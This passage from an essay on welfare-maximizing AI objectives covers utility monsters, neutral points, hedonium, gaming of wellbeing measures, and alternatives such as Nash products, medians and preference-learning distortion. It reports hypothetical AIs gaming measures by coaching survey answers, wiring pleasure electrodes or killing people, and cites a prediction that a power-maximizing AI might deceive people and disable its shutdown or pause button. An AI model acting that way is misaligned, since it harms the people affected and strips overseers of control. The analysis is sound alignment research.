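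A maximizer is also likely to go to an extreme when choosing the size of minds. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, the maximizer would get the most welfare from a vast number of tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, from a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were best.

Giving every being an equal say would mostly prevent any one of them from dominating through the strength of its preferences, but it might also give a thermostat as much weight as a person. An optimizer could then create enormous numbers of simple systems whose preferences are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

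*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the original paper for conflating one being that outweighs humanity with many beings that do so collectively. The distinction matters morally because a billion minds with claims like ours are more like a large country than a utility monster. An optimizer that only adds up welfare would ignore this distinction.

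Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, people should transfer all their resources to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. Leaving humanity 0.01% of resources would be about 99.99% as good by the same standard, and wonderful for people given how rich such a future could be, but a maximizer would still refuse to do it.

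Bostrom has said that he would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for people even if it were morally best to fill the whole universe with pleasure. Haggstrom (2014) questions whether that is consistent with giving morality great weight, because the rest of the universe would be the same either way and the loss of pleasure in the Milky Way would be enormous. A commenter in *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* replies that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions would be "ludicrously monomaniacal". Haggstrom is right that the loss would be enormous on a linear sum of pleasure, but the commenter gives a good reason not to follow such a sum.

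### A wrong zero

Putting the zero point in the wrong place can change whether a life counts as good. Knutsson (2017) reports how two experts rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave a score of 3, and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. Each extra chicken makes the world better by Norwood's score and worse by Shields's. They may disagree about what the chickens' lives are like rather than where zero is, but a mistake about either could reverse the optimizer's decision.

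When an optimizer can choose how many people exist, even a zero that is slightly too low can do a lot of harm. Suppose a person who gets r units of resources has a life satisfaction of √r, so that one person with all 100 units would be at 10. If n people share the resources equally and the neutral point is N, their total is

n(√(100/n) − N) = 10√n − nN,

which is highest when n = 25/N². The table shows what happens if the true neutral point is 2.5 but the optimizer uses a lower one.

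| Neutral point used | People created | Satisfaction of each | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 16 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 2 | −12.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | −150 |

In this example, everyone ends up at twice the neutral point that the optimizer uses. If the optimizer's neutral point is less than half the true one, every life it creates is bad. The six lower survey estimates of the neutral point ranged from 0.56 to 2.54, so the highest was more than four times the lowest.

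Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, believes a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. He could accept 16 people at 2.5 if the neutral point were 1.25. But if a policy creates lives only slightly above neutral, a small error about where neutral is could mean those lives are actually below it.

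Setting the zero too high does harm in the other direction. With a neutral point of 5, an optimizer would count the painless death of someone who would otherwise stay at 4 as an improvement, even if that person was glad to be alive.

### A wrong exchange rate

Suppose an optimizer can use the same resources in two ways. A fast process creates 1,000 blissful minds and 100 tormented ones, while a careful process creates 800 blissful minds and no tormented ones. If each blissful mind counts for 1 and each tormented mind for −λ, the fast process scores 1,000 − 100λ and the careful process scores 800. The fast process scores higher whenever λ is below 2, and an optimizer with a linear objective would then use it for all available resources.

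People's answers fall on both sides of that line. Besides the ratio of about 1.5 to 1 for equally intense mild feelings, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study in which 172 people wanted, on average, about 100 happy people per unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. In another small survey, about 45% of 99 people said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

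If the rate favours happiness, the best use of matter may be *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the term in 2012, along with *dolorium* for matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI making hedonium would leave out any faculty that pleasure doesn't need, perhaps including memory, perception and language. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* points out that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter, including people and animals, into something like hedonium.

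Shulman suggested distinguishing traditional hedonistic utilitarians from those who give more weight to suffering by how much dolorium they would accept in return for hedonium. He also argued that hedonium and dolorium are equally energy-efficient. Knutsson notes that this leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, and that pain might be cheaper to produce than pleasure. An optimizer therefore needs more than an exchange rate between equal amounts of feeling to work out how much suffering it can prevent by giving up some happiness.

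If the rate gives suffering enough weight, the optimizer may prefer an empty world. *Negative utilitarianism*, on Knutsson's definition, requires only that we minimize suffering. In 1955 Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection that a similar view of his own would make it right to destroy the world, and R. N. Smart raised the same objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm apply the objection to AI, arguing that a powerful system told to minimize human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly.

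Even an optimizer that values happiness and gives suffering only a finite weight could conclude that non-existence is best if the future contains enough suffering. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that respects human values, discovers that living creatures' good feelings almost never even balance out their bad ones, and decides that non-existence is in the interest of all future conscious beings. He offers this as a thought experiment rather than a prediction. He also notes that people who think it is bad to be born generally oppose having children but don't oppose letting existing people live.

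Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism is just as vulnerable to the world-destruction objection as negative utilitarianism. It implies that someone should kill everyone in a suffering-free paradise if that made room for other beings with slightly more total wellbeing. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because people accept some killing to prevent harm, such as putting down a badly injured animal.

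His comparison is fair, because neither theory counts killing as bad in itself. It helps negative utilitarians in arguments with traditional ones, but a designer can take it as a reason not to make either theory an AI's only objective.

### Unequal steps

Uneven steps can lead an optimizer to help the wrong person. Suppose the same amount of money can raise either a person at 2 by one reported point or a person at 7 by 1.1 points. An optimizer that treats the steps as equal helps the person at 7. Now suppose the steps are uneven by the amount needed for options A and B to tie, which is 16% longer between 2 and 5 and 13% shorter between 5 and 9. The real gains are then about 1.16 for the person at 2 and 0.96 for the person at 7, so the money should go to the person who is worse off.

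The longer steps could instead be near the top, in which case an optimizer that stretches the bottom of the scale will devote too many resources to the worst off. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a survey in which more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If good experiences vary that much, an optimizer that treats a 10 as one step above a 9 may neglect the best of them.

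For a fixed group of people, these mistakes are limited because scores can't rise above 10. Once the person at 7 reaches 10, the optimizer has to help someone else. Uneven steps can still leave people in misery for longer than necessary, but by themselves they don't give the optimizer a reason to replace everyone.

### Gaming the measure

Many of these outcomes could follow even from a perfect scale. If another being really gains a thousand times as much from every unit of resources, a total view favours giving it everything. *Gaming* is different because the score rises without the improvement the designer wanted.

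An optimizer could game a measure by changing people's reports without changing their feelings. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. An optimizer scored on life satisfaction could more subtly persuade people that a 10 means an ordinary good day. Calibration questions, such as asking people to rate the shade of grey circles, might reveal that people's scales had changed, unless the optimizer also coached people on how to answer them.

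*Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that wellbeing changes slowly, while AI systems can be optimized quickly. A system that updates every day can't wait five years to find out whether its users' lives have improved, which would make it more likely to rely on signals that are easy to change.

An optimizer can also change people's feelings without otherwise improving their lives. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that it might restructure people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as possible. If it had to satisfy desires instead, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie there. A hedonist would not count the electrodes as gaming the scale, because the pleasure would be real, but by other standards they would be, since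 people also want to be happy "for the right reasons", in the words of two psychologists quoted by Aliman and Kester.

Broader measures help with these cases. Aliman and Kester discuss one that adds engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement to positive emotion. A person lying on the ground with electrodes in their head would score badly on most of those. But they point out that an AI told to make everyone flourish could still kill everyone, or secretly kill people until the few who remained all flourished. Both plans meet the instruction because they leave nobody alive who isn't flourishing. A sum of everyone's wellbeing is harder to game in this way, because killing people with good lives lowers the total, although replacing them could raise it.

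Hedonium could be either a success or a case of gaming the scale. Bostrom's AI takes every shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows, such as looking up the results of common computations instead of repeating them. If the definition is wrong, the finished universe may contain no pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an AI that defines pleasure as a reward signal and builds trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest possible number. The optimized images that language models preferred to a cure for cancer raise the same doubt on a smaller scale.

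### The hedonist's defence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes ethical hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. Someone who holds this view can accept a universe of real bliss as the best outcome. No one in it would be bored, even if it looked monotonous to us. In a passage translated by Knutsson, Tännsjö imagines a starry sky where every light is "a blissful robot", and asks why we would not step aside for beings who could live far better lives than ours.

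Muehlhauser and Helm think our negative reaction to such worlds suggests that we value more than pleasure. A hedonist can answer that the reaction shows only how we feel when we imagine hedonium, and that people are bad at imagining minds so different from their own. This objection weakens the evidence from our reaction, but it also weakens the hedonist's case, which depends on our judgement that pleasure is good. People who trust that judgement need a reason to ignore their equally firm judgement that friendship and understanding are good.

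According to Forethought, a research organization, a future full of "happiness machines" would lose almost everything of value if autonomy, knowledge or friendship matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a future of rich human lives might waste most of the resources that could have supported bliss. A maximizer certain of either view would ignore the other.

Even a committed hedonist could object to how an optimizer replaced humanity. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö has written in favour of replacing humanity but not, as far as Knutsson knows, of killing it, and may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. An optimizer that counted only pleasure would choose a peaceful replacement only if it produced at least as much pleasure as a violent one. Hedonists also have more reason than most to worry that an optimizer would game the scale by creating minds that score well but feel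 nothing, because a universe of such minds would be worthless by hedonism's standard.

### Limits of the argument

The optimizer in the first example gave everything to one side because returns never diminished. Suppose instead that each group's welfare grows with the square root of its resources. If people get h of the 100 units, their welfare is √h and the other minds' welfare is 1.01√(100 − h). The optimizer then gives people 49.5 units, and the 2% error raises their share only to 50.5.

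Diminishing returns offer less protection when one group is much more efficient. If that group were 1,000 times as efficient as people, instead of 1.01 times, people would get about one ten-thousandth of a unit. An optimizer may also be able to avoid diminishing returns by creating more minds. A second house adds less to Ann's happiness than the first, but the same resources could give a new mind its first home.

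Diminishing returns to happiness alone can also make an objective more extreme about suffering. Forethought considers a view on which the total value of good things has a maximum, and a flourishing civilization around one star reaches at least half of it. If bad things count separately and just as heavily, a civilization spread across 10²² stars would lose more than half its possible value if one part in 10²² of it were bad. An optimizer with this objective would go to great lengths to eliminate even the smallest amount of suffering.

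Competing goals can also stop an optimizer from going to extremes, but not if all the goals are linear. Suppose the designer adds 0.02 points for every unit that goes to people, to reflect promises made to them. Each unit is now worth 1.02 points if it goes to people and 1.01 if it goes elsewhere, so people get everything. Because the added goal is linear too, it changes who gets the units but doesn't lead the optimizer to divide them.

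Current AI systems don't maximize a single sum of everyone's welfare. Developers align language models using data on human preferences and, in some cases, written principles (van der Maden and colleagues). Those preferences are about which response is better, not how everyone affected will feel. Two wellbeing researchers on an expert panel pointed out that companies currently create AI for profit rather than to support wellbeing (Barrington-Leigh, Frijters and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*).

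Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI, and van der Maden and colleagues cite several researchers who want to build measures of wellbeing into AI systems. A company that rewarded its system for users' wellbeing scores would have to worry about coached answers long before hedonium.

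## Objectives that ask less of the scale

An optimizer that adds up welfare needs a scale with equal steps and a common unit. Many decisions also require a zero point and an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Other objectives don't need some of these, but each has its own drawback.

### Multiplying scores

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed settling a bargain between two people by choosing the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. For Ann and Ben, option A scores 2 × 9 = 18 and option B scores 5 × 5 = 25, so *Nash's product rule* selects B. Halving the unit used for Ann's gains doubles her number in both products, so the scores rise to 36 and 50 and B still scores higher.

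The rule treats equal percentage changes as equally important, so it needs a fixed zero. If the zero is at 0, raising Ann from 2 to 2.1 is a gain of 5%. If the zero is at 1.9, the same change doubles her score measured from there, and the optimizer would let Ben fall from 9 to 5.5 to achieve it. Survey estimates of the neutral point range from 0.56 to 6.05, so an error of that size in placing the zero is quite possible.

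The rule fails when scores are negative, because two people at −5 have the same product as two people at 5. Minimizing the product of the sizes of people's pains doesn't help, because an optimizer would then choose pains of 8 and 1 over pains of 5 and 5, and it would accept almost any agony for Ann if that nearly freed Ben from pain.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms defend *product utilitarianism*, which multiplies people's pleasures instead of adding them. Their method of measuring pleasure by duration gives each person a true zero but an arbitrary unit, which is enough for multiplication. The proposal cannot combine a group's pleasure with its pain, and Browning and Veit (2021) describe several other limits in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*

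One limitation of multiplying people's scores is that we can't use the product to compare groups with different members. Adding a third person who scores 3 out of 10 triples the product. If we record the same scores out of 1, that person scores 0.3, and adding them cuts the product by 70%.

Multiplying scores also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or Ben a 9 and the other a 1. Each can expect a 5, and 5 × 5 = 25, but the product will be 9 however the coin lands. If the alternative is a certain 4 for each, with a product of 16, an optimizer that averages before multiplying will choose the toss. One that multiplies first will refuse it, even though the gamble is better for both people. Narens and Skyrms accept that anyone who uses products under risk must give up either coherent choice or the principle that what is better for everyone is better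 overall. Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same dilemma, since those two requirements together imply a weighted sum.

Narens and Skyrms also suggest keeping the sum by having people negotiate how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. Comparisons would then have "a moral status rather than a factual one". Browning and Veit think Narens and Skyrms abandon factual comparisons too early, because shared biology could ground facts about how strongly different people feel. They may be right, but the biological evidence is still too rough to settle the choice between A and B. A negotiated rate would settle it, although the result could reflect how willing Ann and Ben are to exploit each other.

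### Ranking by the median

Bond and Lang showed that stretching a happiness scale can reverse a comparison of averages. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (*Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, 2019) recommend comparing medians instead, because no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can change which group has the higher median. Bond and Lang's statistical models assumed that feelings follow a bell curve, whose mean and median are the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that the nine findings Bond and Lang reversed still hold for medians. They also confirm Easterlin's observation about the United States without assuming a bell curve.

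An optimizer that maximized the median would ignore how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a third person, Cara, is at 6 under both options. Option A then gives scores of 2, 6 and 9, with a median of 6, and option B gives 5, 5 and 6, with a median of 5. The optimizer picks A, and it would still pick A if Ann's score there fell from 2 to 0. In a population of 101, it would leave 50 people in agony to make the other 51 slightly happier. Maximizing the tenth percentile instead would protect more people and be equally unaffected by relabelling, but it would still ignore how badly off people below that point are.

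Medians also don't correct for people using the scale differently. Oparina and Srisuma (2019), in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, found signs of misreported life satisfaction in 26 of 32 social groups in a large British survey. They estimate that women overstate their satisfaction relative to men. If so, the median woman could appear more satisfied than the median man when she is less satisfied, and relabelling the scale in the same way for everyone would never reveal the error. Their estimate assumes that measures of mental state and neuroticism are related to people's answers only through their true satisfaction, which they can't test.

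### Counting unpleasant time

Alan Krueger, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues designed the *U-index* to avoid comparing people's units. It is the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. People divide their day into episodes and rate several feelings in each, and an episode is unpleasant if the strongest feeling is negative. A painful run counts as pleasant if the runner rates happiness higher than pain. Two people can use completely different scales, as long as each of them uses one scale for both good and bad feelings.

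The economist William Nordhaus objected that emotions have no natural zero or unit, even for one person at one moment. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues' *Rejoinder* (2009) replies that if people can tell which of two pains is worse, there is no obvious reason why they can't tell whether they feel more pain than pleasure. This reply is convincing for a sprained ankle, but less so for eating chocolate while pinching a finger. In such a mixed case, a small error can change the classification of the whole episode from pleasant to unpleasant.

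The U-index doesn't require anyone to say how much happiness balances how much suffering, but an optimizer that minimizes it treats every unpleasant hour as equally bad. Suppose Ann is mildly irritated for four of her 16 waking hours and Ben spends one of his in a severe cluster headache. Her U-index is 25% and his is 6%, so an optimizer that could end only her irritation or his headache would end her irritation.

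It might also discourage people from looking after their children, because Krueger and colleagues find that people experience child care as particularly unpleasant while they are doing it. The economist George Loewenstein complained that moment-to-moment feelings leave out much of what makes life worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues agree that the index omits meaning and fulfilment, and they never offered it as a complete measure of wellbeing. An optimizer whose only goal was to lower the index would favour creating huge numbers of mildly contented minds, since each one would reduce the share of time that is unpleasant without relieving anyone's suffering.

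### Choosing only when the scales agree

Amartya Sen proposed a compromise between assuming an exact common unit and assuming none. Under *partial comparability*, we consider a range of possible units and rank one option above another only if its total welfare is higher for every choice of units in that range. Sen's example was Nero enjoying the burning of Rome. If Nero gained 10 points and 100,000 other Romans lost one point each, his unit would have to be more than 10,000 times as large as theirs for the fire to raise total welfare.

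Option B beats option A if one of Ann's points is worth more than 1.33 of Ben's. An optimizer could choose B if the evidence put that value between 1.5 and 3, and A if the evidence put it between 0.8 and 1.2. But in the survey of Americans that used circles and vignettes, most people's stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Two strangers' units could therefore differ by a factor of four in either direction, which leaves A and B unranked. Many other decisions that help one person and hurt another would also be unranked, and the designer would have to decide what the optimizer does in those cases. Having it do nothing would favor whoever gains from the status quo.

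In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) argues against giving an AI a single utility function when its objectives can't be reduced to one another. He suggests an incomplete ranking or a set of complete rankings, each with a probability. He also works out how much uncertainty such an AI must have to respect conflicting moral judgements.

Suppose population X has ten people at welfare 8, Y has the same ten people and another ten at 3, and Z has twenty people at 6. Someone might judge that Y is at least as good as X because the extra lives are good, that Z is better than Y because it has more welfare and shares it equally, and that X is better than Z because the people in it have better lives. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these judgements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore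 has a probability of 1/3 or more of being violated. When n judgements conflict in this way, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about how uncertain objectives relate to severe unintended consequences from AI. The effect of uncertainty depends largely on how the AI uses it. If the AI maximizes the expected score, it has a single utility function again. A 1% chance that another kind of mind gains 1,000 points from each unit of resources would count as 10 expected points, so the AI would favor that mind over people who are certain to gain 1 point per unit.

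Averaging can also give contradictory answers. Suppose Ann's unit is equally likely to be half as large as Ben's or four times as large.

| Unit used for the average | Ann's average loss under A | Ben's average gain under A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | (1.5 + 12) / 2 = 6.75 | 4 | B |
| Ann's | 3 | (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 | A |

Both rows use the same probabilities. The answer changes because averaging requires a fixed unit, and the optimizer is uncertain which unit to use.

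### Training on comparisons alone

Developers who train language models usually show people two responses and record which one they prefer, rather than asking for welfare scores. Social choice theorists measure how much welfare such a method can lose by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the model could have achieved to the average utility it did achieve. With a distortion of 2, the model might achieve only half of what was possible.

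Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive limits on distortion that Halpern and colleagues include in their review. Each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses response y over response z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−η(u(y) − u(z)))).

The higher η is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. Suppose η is 5, 70% of people prefer y by 0.2, and the other 30% prefer z by 1. Then y wins 51.4% of comparisons, although z's average utility is higher by 0.16. But y would also win 51.4% of comparisons if everyone preferred it by 0.011, and then y would be the better response. A developer who sees only the win rate can't tell these two populations apart.

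If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1).

| η | How often people choose a response they prefer by 1 | Lowest distortion anyone can guarantee | Share of possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people more reliably choose the response they prefer, because occasional mistakes show which preferences are weak. Without those mistakes, their choices reveal only a ranking.

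The standard method, which fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons, does worse than this minimum. When η is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about η, twice the minimum, and may grow as fast as η². Developers also keep the trained model close to its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with η or have no limit, depending on how developers select the pairs people compare.

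*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum, even when the model must stay close to its original behaviour. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in pairwise comparisons. Such a mixture is an equilibrium in Nash's game theory, and finding it doesn't involve multiplying utilities.

Showing different responses to different people can reduce the conflict. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to every group in a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This works for coffee because Ann and Ben can each have a different one, but each of options A and B affects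 them both.

Asking each person more questions would also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, and a developer could then optimize the product of utilities or apply any other rule.

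All these results assume that everyone has the same η and that utilities share a scale from 0 to 1. If people like Ben simply chose more carefully than people like Ann, the model would treat that difference as strength of feeling. The bounds show how much welfare a developer can lose by not observing a common unit, but they assume that the unit exists.

### Human power instead of welfare

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, instead of their welfare. The AI doesn't need to know how anyone feels or what they currently want.

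For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it. In the version Heitzig and Potham tested, the AI adds the squares of these probabilities to get a number X. If Ann can choose any of four outcomes and be sure of getting it, her X is 4. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of those outcomes, her X is 4 × 0.5² = 1, the same as if she had a single certain outcome and no choice.

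At each moment, the AI prefers a smaller total of 1/X across people. Suppose option A lets Ann achieve any of two goals and Ben any of nine, while option B lets each achieve any of five. The totals are 1/2 + 1/9 = 0.61 for A and 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40 for B, so the AI prefers B.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so nobody becomes a utility monster by feeling or wanting something more intensely. Heitzig and Potham point out that if Ann and Ben each have at least two options, nothing the AI gives Ben can make up for reducing Ann to one. But this protection can fail when several people gain. If Ann, Ben and Cara have two options each, the total the AI tries to lower is 1.5 (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2). Leaving Ann with one option and giving Ben and Cara five each lowers it to 1.4 (1 + 1/5 + 1/5), so the AI would do it.

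The AI also *softens* its maximization, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if their measure omits something important. They tested the proposal in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, without being told where the person wanted to go.

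That is encouraging, but the test involved one simulated person and no opportunity for deception. Heitzig and Potham themselves predict some worrying behaviour in other situations. The AI might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more goals. It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because it couldn't help anyone afterwards, and it might disable a pause button too.

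Power is also an incomplete substitute for welfare. Someone with severe depression may have many options and enjoy none of them, and the measure leaves out the suffering of animals and digital minds. The list of people also has to be fixed, because each person adds a positive amount to the total that the AI is designed to reduce, so removing people from the list would improve its score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and deciding who counts as human could cause problems.

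### Dividing resources when the scale is wrong

Maximizing the plain sum gave all 100 units of resources to other minds when they seemed to gain 1.01 points per unit and people gained 1. The table shows how many units people would get under other objectives, both in that case and if the other minds' measured gain were 1,000 points per unit.

| Objective | Other minds gain 1.01 | Other minds gain 1,000 |
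|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 |
| Softened sum, on average | 42 | 0.001 |
| Expected sum, if the other minds have a 1% chance of feeling anything | 100 | 0 |
| Welfare of the worse-off group | 50.2 | 99.9 |
| Product of the two groups' welfare | 50 | 50 |

The softened optimizer chooses each division with a probability proportional to exp(total welfare). This gives some protection when the two groups' scores are close, but little when the scale has a large error. Stronger optimization also weakens the protection. Multiplying the total by 10 inside the exponential reduces people's average share in the first column from 42 units to 10.

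Maximizing the welfare of the worse-off group prevents a supposed utility monster from taking everything, but it can lead to the opposite mistake. If the other minds really gain only 1 point per unit, the 0.1 units they receive in the last column leave them with almost nothing.

Only the product rule gives the same division whatever the measurements are, because it treats the two groups as two equal parties. If it multiplied the welfare of individuals instead, 8 billion people sharing resources with 8 trillion other minds would get about 0.1% of the total. Someone has to decide who the parties are before the optimizer starts, and the optimizer must not be able to create more parties.

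Partial comparability gives no ranking here if the other minds' gain could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 points. An optimizer that makes no change when there is no ranking wouldn't take everything from either group, but one that acts on its best guess would make the same choice as one that maximizes the plain sum.
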